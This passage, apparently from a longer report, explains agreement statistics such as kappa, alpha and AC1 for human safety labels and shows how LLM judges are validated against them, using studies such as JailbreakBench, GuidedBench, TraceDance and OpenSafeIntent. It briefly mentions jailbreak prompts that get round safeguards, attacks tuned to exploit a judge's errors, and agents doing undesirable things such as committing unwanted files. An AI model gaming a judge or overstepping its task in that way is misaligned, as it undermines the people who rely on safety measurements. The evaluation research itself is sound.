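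| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| **Agreement on unsafe items** | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| **Agreement on safe items** | 0.85 | 0.92 |

In the first set, each grader calls half the responses unsafe. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.50, so AC1 is also 0.70.

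In the second set, each grader calls only 10% of responses unsafe. Chance agreement for kappa rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, leaving little room for agreement beyond chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.82.

The last two rows of the table separate the two labels. For the unsafe label, the formula is

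**agreement on unsafe items = 2 × (items both call unsafe) / (A's unsafe labels + B's unsafe labels)**

In the second set, agreement on unsafe responses is 2 × 5 / (20 + 20), or 0.25. When one grader called a response unsafe, the other agreed only a quarter of the time, compared with 92% of the time for safe responses. Overall agreement still looked good because there were so many safe responses.

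Both graders would report an unsafe rate of 10% for the second model, but they agreed on only five of the 35 responses that at least one of them flagged. Anyone who wanted to study the model's failures, or to test an LLM judge on them, would get a very different list from each grader.

### The dispute over rare labels

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high, as in the second set of labels above. The second is that kappa can rise when graders differ more in how often they use a label. Suppose that in the same set, grader A had labelled all 30 disputed responses "unsafe" and grader B had labelled them all "safe". A would then have flagged 35 responses and B only five. Percentage agreement would still be 85%, but Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.17 to 0.22. Alpha would stay at 0.17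 and AC1 at 0.82, because both pool the graders' labels before estimating chance agreement.

The second paradox is a good reason to prefer alpha or Fleiss's kappa to Cohen's kappa. The first is harder to resolve because it also affects alpha and Fleiss's kappa.

An example from Gwet supports the argument that kappa is unfairly low. Two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven, for 94.4% agreement. Scott's pi, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet calls this the opposite of what intuition suggests.

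Gwet also argues mathematically that if each rater is equally accurate on people with and without the trait, and the raters' errors are independent, their percentage agreement doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but kappa does. Kappa peaks when half the people have the trait and falls to zero as the trait becomes universal or disappears. Gwet concludes that kappa and pi estimate chance agreement badly when a trait is very common or very rare. Xie (2013) likewise argues that AC1 is a better choice than kappa for categorical ratings.

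**The low value is arguably right.** In Gwet's example, one rater found two people without the trait and the other found five, but they never chose the same person. Their 94.4% agreement was all on the common category, which required little skill, so it is no evidence that either could recognise the rare one.

For a harsher test of AC1, suppose that grader B stops reading and marks all 200 responses in the second set "safe", while A's labels stay the same. Percentage agreement rises to 90% because A had called 180 responses safe. Kappa falls to 0, as it should when one grader's labels contain no information. But AC1 rises from 0.82 to 0.89, so a developer relying on it would conclude that agreement had improved.

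The problem comes from how AC1 estimates guessing. Its formula gives a 100% probability that at least one grader guessed in the first set of labels, and 36% in the second. The only difference between the sets is that the second model was safer, which is weak evidence that the graders were more certain. Gwet also assumes that graders who don't guess are right, but safety graders can be sure of a wrong label because they have misread the guide.

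Kappa corrects for chance as if graders sometimes ignored the response and picked a label to fill a quota, which is unrealistic. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* identifies 24 assumptions behind the various agreement coefficients and illustrates them with 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities.

Krippendorff and his critics disagree partly about what reliability means. For Krippendorff, it is how far the data can be trusted as a basis for analysis. If every item has the same label, the data can't distinguish one item from another, however well the graders agree. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff by some of his critics, calls this meaning an arbitrary redefinition. They take reliability between graders to be how far the graders agree, and say that Krippendorff once treated "reliability" and "agreement" as synonyms.

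Gwet's own formulas help show why both sides are partly right. Suppose two graders each correctly label 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones, and make errors independently. The table shows how measured agreement changes as unsafe responses become rarer.

| Responses that are truly unsafe | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 | "Unsafe" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
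| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 8% |

The graders are equally skilled in every row, so someone deciding whether to rehire them can reasonably object that kappa falls. But as unsafe responses become rarer, the graders' "unsafe" labels become much less trustworthy, because false alarms on safe responses come to outnumber the real cases. Kappa reflects this, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to use the labels.

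A safety benchmark usually exists to find and count the rare unsafe responses, so for most of its readers a low kappa is a useful warning and a high AC1 can be misleading. But a low kappa doesn't prove that the graders were careless or that the guide was bad.

The table also shows that a developer can raise kappa without improving the grading. If the same graders labelled a sample in which half the responses were unsafe instead of 5%, their kappa would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. Adding unsafe responses is a sensible way to test whether graders can recognise them, but the resulting kappa doesn't describe agreement on the full dataset. For the same reason, kappas from benchmarks with different unsafe rates aren't comparable.

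### Weights for severity scales

Unweighted kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as badly as a 1 against a 5. That makes little sense on a severity scale, where a one-point difference may be a matter of taste. Weighted kappa, which Cohen proposed in 1968, gives partial credit according to distance. Klein sets out the general formula:

**credit = 1 − (distance between the two scores / length of the scale)^a**

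Setting a to 1 gives linear weights, and setting it to 2 gives quadratic weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, two scores one point apart get a credit of 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights. The weighted coefficient uses these credits to calculate both observed and chance agreement. Alpha and AC2 can account for distance in a similar way.

The choice of weights can substantially change the result. Suppose that two graders score 100 responses and each uses every score from 1 to 5 exactly 20 times. They give the same score to 60 responses and differ by one point on the other 40, with the differences spread evenly along the scale and in both directions.

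| Calculation | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Linear weights | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Pass or fail, with 3 or more failing | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

A paper could honestly report any of these figures, so readers need to know which weights it used. Quadratic weights penalize small differences the least, and kappa calculated with them is close to an ICC.

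The last row is the one that matters if the benchmark turns severity into a verdict. If one grader scores a response 2 and another scores it 3, quadratic weights give them almost full credit for agreement, but their scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Developers should therefore calculate agreement again after applying the cutoff.

Weighted kappa also needs enough responses for its standard error to be reliable. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal*, used simulations to put the minimum at 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. An earlier estimate was 200. A sample that meets the minimum gives a valid calculation, but the result may still be imprecise.

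### TraceDance: 81% agreement on mostly failing responses

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tests from records of AI agents doing real work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as editing code. Each test shows another model the record up to just before the agent did something undesirable, such as committing unwanted files, and has that model produce the next step.

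To check the grading, two of eight annotators scored each response from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. The annotators agreed on pass or fail for 81.0% of 84 responses, but their kappa was only 0.31. They passed 16.7% of responses, so failing every response would have matched 83.3% of the human ratings.

The published percentages imply that both annotators passed six responses, both failed 62, and they disagreed on 16. Agreement was therefore 0.89 on failures but only 0.43 on passes. AC1 would have been about 0.74, which makes agreement on the same labels look much higher. Because the pairs of annotators varied, Fleiss's kappa fits the design better than Cohen's, but here it is also 0.31.

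The annotators disagreed most about passes, which were the rare label in this study, and the paper's main result is a pass rate, which averaged 26.7% over nine models. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring guides, since the annotators complained most often that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear. The 84 responses also exclude 16 sampled cases that both annotators did not accept as valid tests, which probably removed some of the hardest material.

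The automated judges also matched the annotators 81.0% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.40. The judges passed more responses than the annotators did, which lowered the agreement expected by chance. Two comparisons can therefore have the same percentage agreement but different kappas. Min and colleagues report percentage agreement and kappa along with the 83.3% baseline, so readers can see that the 81.0% means little by itself.

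### Eight models, three agreement statistics

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested eight models that accept text and images on 726 hostile prompts, half of which included images. Seventeen annotators rated the first four models' responses and 12 rated those of the next four, producing 82,256 ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The study reports exact agreement, alpha and AC2.

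| Model | Rated "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 66.1% | 67.1% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61.4% | 60.4% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 37.6% | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 45.1% | 46.1% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 70.8% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89.3% | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
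| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 61.7% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

The two Claude models have the highest AC2 values but two of the three lowest alphas. Readers who saw only AC2 would think that graders found Claude's responses the easiest to judge.

A high share of harmless ratings doesn't fully explain the low alphas. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same share, yet their alphas were 0.936 and 0.360. Ford and colleagues point out that disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly between neighbouring scores, which AC2 penalises only lightly. But alpha must have included partial credit for close scores too, because it was higher than exact agreement for GPT-4o. That couldn't happen if every mismatch counted in full.

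Claude Sonnet 4.5's narrow range of scores probably lowered its alpha. When its responses didn't get a 1, they usually got a 2, while GPT-4o's more often got a 3, 4 or 5. Alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from the whole range of scores. If nearly all the scores are 1 or 2, little disagreement is expected, so a one-point difference lowers alpha more than it would if the scores were more spread out. Graders may also have disagreed about which Claude responses were harmful.

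Refusals could also affect the agreement figures, but the study does not say how it counted them. Annotators flagged standard refusals separately, and these made up 63% of GPT-4o's ratings but under 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If the study treated a refusal as its own level, easy agreement about refusals would have raised GPT-4o's alpha. Something like this seems to have happened. With 89.3% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings in one category and about 16 ratings per response, pairs of annotators must have agreed on the five-point score at least 78% of the time. The study reports 64.5%, so it must have calculated exact agreement in some other way.

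Ford and colleagues' description of agreement as "generally strong" is fair for GPT-4o and the Qwen models, but not for the Claude models or GPT-5, at least if a reader wants to know which of those models' responses were harmful.

### Negative values

A very small number of cases can make kappa or alpha negative. In Gwet's example, the coefficient would have been positive if both raters had agreed that one more of the people they rated did not have the trait. A negative value can also mean that one grader reversed the scale, so the first thing to check is whether both graders thought 5 was the harmful end.

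Alpha can also be negative when each grader applies a firm standard but the standards differ, as apparently happened on one scale with the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. Alpha pools all the graders' scores, so a consistent difference in strictness counts as disagreement.

If both graders label every response "safe", kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0) and AC1 is 1. The developer should report that the sample contained no unsafe labels, because neither coefficient can show whether the graders would have recognised an unsafe response.

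### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from a small sample can be far from the value that a larger sample would give. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is bootstrapping, which works by resampling the items:

1. Draw 200 responses at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labels on a response together, and calculate the coefficient for the new sample.
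3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

If several models answered each prompt, the developer should resample prompts rather than individual responses, because answers to the same prompt tend to raise the same difficulties.

For the two sets of 200 labels, a standard approximation gives a kappa interval of about 0.60 to 0.80 for the first set and roughly 0 to 0.36 for the second. The second interval is almost twice as wide, despite the same number of responses, because the second set's kappa depends heavily on only five shared "unsafe" labels. For the annotators in *TraceDance*, the same method gives about 0.05 to 0.57.

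Resampling items doesn't show how the coefficient would vary with different graders. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that every published method for estimating a coefficient's uncertainty ignored this source of variation. Klein describes Gwet's remedy, which leaves out one grader at a time, recalculates the coefficient and measures how much it changes. The developer then adds the variance from these changes to the variance from sampling items. The method needs at least three graders. With two, the interval describes only how that pair would do on more items, not how a new pair would do.

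### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe agreement with words from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, a coefficient below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries. Joseph Fleiss proposed a different, equally arbitrary set, in which anything above 0.75 is excellent and anything below 0.40 is poor.

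Equally accurate graders can get different agreement ratings depending on how many labels they choose from. If two graders are each right 85% of the time and make errors independently, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial".

Klein relays another objection from Gwet, that looking up a single number ignores its margin of error. Gwet would add up the probabilities that the true value lies in each band, starting from the top, and use the first band at which the total passes 95%. For the *TraceDance* annotators, the probability that the true kappa is above 0.20 is about 80%, and the probability that it is above 0 is about 99%. Gwet's method therefore supports only the label "slight", although the published kappa of 0.31 falls in the "fair" band.

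Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. Researchers who follow them rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. These limits come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news articles, and the minimum is supposed to be higher when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned the 0.8 limit for computational linguistics because researchers there use coded data differently from content analysts in the 1970s, who typically looked for a correlation between two coded variables.

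A safety benchmark's estimate of the unsafe rate can be accurate despite many random labeling errors if they cancel out, but it can be badly wrong even at an alpha of 0.85 if all the graders share a misreading. A benchmark that publishes a list of dangerous responses needs each label to be right.

Whether the second set of 200 labels seems reliable depends on which statistic and cut-offs a developer uses. A developer who calculated alpha and followed Krippendorff would discard the labels, while one who calculated AC1 and used Landis and Koch would call agreement "almost perfect".

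### Choosing a statistic

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure so that researchers don't have to pick from a long list. It is a sensible default for safety labels because it can be used when graders change, labels are missing or severity is rated on a scale. But no coefficient can replace the counts behind it. With two graders and two labels, a reader can calculate every statistic for categories in this section from just the four counts.

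| Situation | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, same two graders | Cohen's kappa or alpha | All four counts, and agreement on unsafe and safe items separately |
| Safe or unsafe, changing graders or missing labels | Alpha | Percentage agreement over pairs, and the number of labels per item |
| Very few unsafe labels | Agreement on unsafe items, with alpha | The match rate from marking everything "safe"; AC1 only as an extra |
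| Several unordered labels, such as safe, unsafe and refusal | Alpha or Fleiss's kappa | Agreement on each label |
| Ordered severity scores | Alpha for ordered data, or weighted kappa | The weights, exact agreement, and agreement after any cutoff |
| Severity scores averaged into a result | Absolute-agreement ICC | Each grader's average, and whether the ICC is for one grader or for the panel's average |
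| Every label the same | None | The counts, and a separate test on responses that are likely to be unsafe |

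## Carrying human labels into automated judging and benchmark scores

Before an LLM judge labels most of a benchmark's responses, human graders usually label a few hundred, and the developer chooses or tunes a judge to match those labels well. The published unsafe rate therefore includes both the graders' errors and the judge's, and the developer can measure the judge's errors only by treating the human labels as correct.

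### How JailbreakBench chose its judge

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is an early, well-documented example. It measures how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, obtain harmful answers. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak prompts and responses. They agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority label became the reference. The researchers added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, a collection of prompts that only sound dangerous, and ran six candidate judges on all 300.

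| Judge | Agreement with reference labels | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The percentages imply that the set contained 110 harmful responses and 190 safe ones. Llama Guard and HarmBench's judge differ by only six points in agreement, but Llama Guard missed 67 of the harmful responses, while HarmBench's judge wrongly flagged 51 of the safe ones. If only 10% of the responses had been harmful, Llama Guard's agreement would have been about 86%, against 75% for HarmBench's judge, even though Llama Guard would still have missed most of the harmful responses.

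The best two judges were almost equally accurate, differing by one response out of 300. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 was expensive to query and OpenAI could change it at any time. They also barred people who submit attacks or defences from using the judge themselves, because an attack tuned against a judge may end up triggering its errors instead of obtaining harmful content.

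Developers still check automated judges against a few hundred human labels, but many now ask the judge for more than a single overall verdict. In *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge looks for specific pieces of content in each response, an average of 4.3 per question, and the score is the share it finds. The most successful jailbreak method scored about 30%, compared with claimed success rates above 90% for some methods on older benchmarks. Partial credit and rewritten questions explain some of that drop, so it doesn't measure how wrong the older judges were.

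AI companies also combine automated and human evaluation in their internal tests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's models grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations, with additional human review. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

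### How judge errors distort an unsafe rate

*Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

The judge's flags include the unsafe responses it catches and the safe responses it flags by mistake. Adding the two gives

**observed unsafe rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate**

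The table applies this to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which most developers would consider good.

| True unsafe rate | Unsafe responses caught | False alarms | Observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 5% | 4.50% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| 15% | 13.50% | 4.25% | 17.75% |
| 60% | 54.00% | 2.00% | 56.00% |

A model with a true unsafe rate of 15% is three times as unsafe as one with 5%, but this judge's labels make it look less than twice as unsafe. More than half of the safer model's flagged responses are false alarms. A model that never produced an unsafe response would score 5%, which is fifty times the limit for AILuminate's top grade. A judge with a false-positive rate of 37.9%, like the one in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, would give that model a score of 37.9%.

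False alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For the judge in the table, this happens at 33.3%. The judge makes models look more dangerous than they are below that rate and safer than they are above it. By the error rates Chao and colleagues report, Llama-3-70B would overstate any attack success rate below about 68%, although they describe it as a conservative choice that might lower measured success.

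A judge can also report nearly the right rate of harmful responses because its errors offset each other. If 10% of a model's responses were harmful, Llama-3-70B would report about 20% and Llama Guard about 12%. Llama Guard comes closer because the many harmful responses it misses offset its false alarms. If half the responses were harmful, Llama Guard would report only 24%, compared with 53% for Llama-3-70B.

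### Correcting the rate

Since the observed rate follows from the true rate and the judge's errors, a developer can work backwards. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides of the formula leaves the true rate multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate), so

**true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

For the observed rate of 9.25%, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. "True" here means only what the human graders would have said, so if they were too lenient, the corrected rate will reflect the same bias.

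The correction works only if the developer has estimated the judge's error rates well. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 200 safe responses in the labelled sample, its estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9%. For a model with an observed rate of 9.25%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 7.5% down to 0.3%. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters less at this level. If the judge caught 27 of 30 unsafe responses, the interval for its sensitivity is wide, from 74% to 97%, but it moves the corrected rate only between 6.2% and 4.6%. A developer who expects harm to be rare should therefore have people label plenty of safe responses.

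The error rates must also hold for each model under test, and JailbreakBench's results show that they may not. A well-known handwritten jailbreak failed on all 100 requests against each of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A judge that flagged 11.6% of safe responses regardless of their content would have flagged about 12 of each model's 100 responses. Putting the observed 0% into the correction formula gives an impossible unsafe rate of −14%. The judge probably made fewer errors here because these models gave plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, whereas more than half the safe responses in the labelled set came from XSTest, whose harmless content resembles harmful content.

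*GuidedBench* offers more direct evidence. Huang and colleagues gathered five kinds of failed jailbreak responses and counted how often each evaluation system flagged them as successful. HarmBench's judge flagged 63.6% of responses that only reworded the request, but only 13.3% of those that declined the request and gave general advice. StrongREJECT's judge flagged 38.8% of responses that misunderstood the question and 11.4% of garbled ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the responses and a few did contain something harmful. The differences are still large enough to matter when comparing a model that tends to restate requests with one that tends to offer general advice.

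A shared correction can make such a problem worse. Suppose two models both have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of each model's unsafe responses. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe responses, which are mostly blunt refusals, and 10% of the second's, which are mostly careful partial answers. The observed rates are 10.8% and 18%. Correcting both with an average false-positive rate of 5% gives 6.8% and 15.3%, so the false gap grows from 7.2 points to 8.5. The correction also can't fix a wrong ranking, because it applies the same formula to every model and leaves their order unchanged.

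A safer method is to have people label a random sample of each model's responses. Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of one model's 5,000 responses. People label 200 of them and mark 20 as unsafe, while the judge flagged 26 of the same 200. The judge overstated the rate in the sample by three points, so the developer subtracts that from 13.5% and reports 10.5%. If the judge and the people disagreed on ten of the 200 responses, the 95% margin is about ±3 points, compared with ±4 from the human labels alone.

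This modest gain depends on a good judge. When about 10% of responses are unsafe, the gain disappears once the judge and the human graders disagree on about 9% of all responses, which is roughly how often JailbreakBench's best judge differed from the benchmark's reference labels. A developer with such a judge could estimate the overall unsafe rate just as well from the 200 human labels alone.

### Comparing a judge with people fairly

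Developers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with the human majority at least as often as the humans agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority label is less likely to be wrong than one person's label.

Three graders who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree in pairs on 82% of items, but their majority label is right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time will match the majority label on 87.8% of items, so it seems almost six points better than a person although it is equally accurate. Even a judge that was right only 84% of the time would match the majority label about as often as two graders match each other.

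Comparing each grader with the majority of all three, by contrast, overstates agreement, because the grader's own vote helps decide the majority. A grader in this example would match that majority 91% of the time.

The fairer method is a leave-one-out comparison:

1. Set aside one grader and combine the labels of the others.
2. Measure how closely the grader who was set aside matches the combined label.
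3. Measure how closely the judge matches the same combined label.
4. Repeat for every grader and average the results.

If four graders are each right 90% of the time and one is set aside, that grader and an equally accurate automated judge will each agree with the majority of the other three 87.8% of the time. Yes-or-no labels need at least four graders for this comparison, because setting aside one of three leaves two, who can tie. Severity scores don't have this problem because they can be averaged.

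*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) made nearly this comparison. Each of its 115 sets of prompts asks for the same help with a benign purpose, an ambiguous ("dual-use") one and a malicious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the harm in each response from 0 to 3. To check its scores, four computer science undergraduates scored responses to 120 prompts. The table gives the average distance from the graders' mean score, and a negative lean means that the judge gave lower harm scores than the graders did.

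| Prompts | Judge's error | One person's error | Judge's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Dual-use | 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.29 |

Uppaal and colleagues call the judge's harm scores close to human level, which is fair for the bottom row. But the judge did better than a person on the easy prompts and clearly worse on the dual-use ones, which are the benchmark's main subject. Nearly all of its error on the dual-use prompts came from being too lenient. By the judge's labels, models stayed safe across all five wordings of a dual-use prompt only 53% of the time on average. If the students were right, the real figure is probably lower.

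The comparison still slightly favours the judge, because it measures the judge against the mean of four people and each person against the mean of three. This difference would lower an equally good grader's error by only about 3%. A larger gap is that all the checked responses came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, while the benchmark ranks 20 models. The students also weren't specialists in the harms they scored, and two of the four were co-authors, so the judge may look lenient partly because the students were strict.

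The same judge did much worse on helpfulness, which it scored from 1 to 4. Its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.26 for a person. On benign prompts, the errors were 0.65 and 0.16. A developer who validated only the harm scores would miss this, so developers need to validate a judge separately on each question it answers.

*GuidedBench* compares graders one against one, which also avoids the majority's advantage. Two experts independently labelled 700 instances drawn at random from 32,491.

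| | Other expert | DeepSeek-v3 | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 93.43% | 97.14% | 92.49% | 92.79% |
| Expert B | 93.43% | 94.86% | 88.54% | 89.47% |

Both experts agreed more with DeepSeek-v3, which produced the benchmark's published scores, than with each other. They agreed less with the other two models. A differed from DeepSeek-v3 on 20 instances, B differed from it on 36, and the experts differed from each other on 46. If every label was a yes or no, as the benchmark's scoring points are, then both experts differed from DeepSeek-v3 on only five instances, and where the experts differed from each other, DeepSeek-v3 matched A 31 times and B 15 times.

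That is good evidence that DeepSeek-v3 could stand in for either expert on this task. But the task is narrow, since the judge only checks whether particular content is present. Most jailbreaks also failed, and seven of the ten methods earned less than 15% of the scoring points on average. Someone who marked every point absent would probably have matched more than 80% of the labels, so the agreement percentages need a chance-corrected coefficient beside them.

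Automated judges may do worse without a checklist. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Other researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing between research proposals is a different skill from recognising harm, but the result shows that a strong model from 2026 can still fall well short of people on a matter of judgement.

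### When the judge learns from one person

When a benchmark has only one human grader, a leave-one-out comparison is impossible because there is nobody to compare the grader with. The developer can report only how well the automated judge matches that grader, and high agreement shows that the judge has learned to imitate them.

A judge's close agreement with human labels proves little, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study show. Under one pass-or-fail cutoff, C failed at least 92% of responses and A almost none. Suppose a developer used that cutoff, tuned one judge to C's labels and another to A's, and each judge matched its psychiatrist 95% of the time. Both judges would pass validation with the same high agreement, but on similar responses C's judge would fail at least 87% and A's at most about 5%.

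Tuning a judge also applies one person's standard to many more responses. An expert who misreads a rule while labelling 800 responses can mislabel only those 800, but a judge tuned to those labels can repeat the misreading on every response from every model later tested with it. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark faces this risk because a single reviewer supplied 95% of the labels behind its judge. A judge with fixed settings doesn't drift as a person can, but its consistency isn't evidence that the expert's standard is correct.

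A developer can test whether a judge is only imitating the expert it was tuned to match by having a second expert, who did not help tune it, label a few hundred new responses. Suppose the two experts agree on 80% of them, and the judge matches the first expert on 95% and the second on 80%. The judge has then also reproduced the first expert's disagreements with the second. A judge that matched both experts more often than they matched each other, as DeepSeek-v3 did in *GuidedBench*, would be harder to dismiss as a copy of one of them.

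The responses in this test have to be new, even if the first expert labels them too. A judge tuned and tested on the same 300 responses may have picked up accidental features of them. Choosing the best of several judges on one labelled set causes a milder version of this problem, because the winner's figure is partly luck.

### Anthropic's advice on automated graders

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its own recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations*, on 13 November 2026. The paper starts from the premise that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants developers to prioritise deciding what to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise.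 It recommends human experts for the validation and suggests that they work with measurement specialists to design the evaluation. The experts can establish what counts as an appropriate response, while the specialists decide how to sample and score responses.

Anthropic gives more detail in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers applying for grants to study how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic asks applicants to calibrate graders against expert labels, publish the agreement and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It also suggests splitting a complicated judgement into several pass-or-fail questions and involving experts, particularly in borderline cases. *OpenSafeIntent*'s results support that last suggestion, since its judge erred most on ambiguous requests.

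The guidance also recommends considering a scoring model different from the models under test, and lists a model that "grades itself or its relatives" among common faults. *OpenSafeIntent* has this fault, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own responses and those of Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes a practice that comes close to this fault, in which its own models grade Claude, although the added human review gives some protection.

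The guidance's requirements on agreement are weaker than the arithmetic above would justify. It sets no minimum and doesn't ask for false alarms and misses separately. An applicant could satisfy it with one percentage for one model's responses, and a reader who wanted to correct another model's unsafe rate would not have the error rates the formula needs.

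## What a benchmark should report about its labels

Readers can judge a benchmark's labels only from what its developers publish about them, and most research papers give few details. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues checked 284 papers for 20 details about their human graders and grading methods. This is the review Spurthi Tallam cites in the Hindustan Times.

The researchers started with 9,172 papers from major computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used keywords and three language models to narrow these to 1,891 papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. They then drew 356 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and confirmed that 284 qualified.

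| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities the graders judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Instructions to graders | 52% |
| An agreement figure | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | 30% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |

More than half the papers gave no agreement figure, and about 70% didn't explain how they settled disagreements. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a paper with one grader has no agreement to report. But only 51% of the papers that reported having several graders gave an agreement figure. Reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human labels to check an LLM judge.

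Only 26 of the 284 papers in the review concerned safety and jailbreaks, and the rest covered tasks such as dialogue and summarisation, so its percentages don't describe safety benchmarks specifically. Five people read separate batches, so most papers had only one reader, although one of the two lead authors checked 105 of the papers that others had read. In a trial on five papers, the three other readers matched the lead authors' agreed answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The percentages are therefore approximate. They are also generous, because any information about a detail, however vague, counted as reporting it.

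The 20 details didn't include releasing individual labels. An older survey in *LongEval* (2023) suggests that releasing them is even rarer. Of 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries, 12 reported agreement and only two released the raw ratings.

### What STREAM requires

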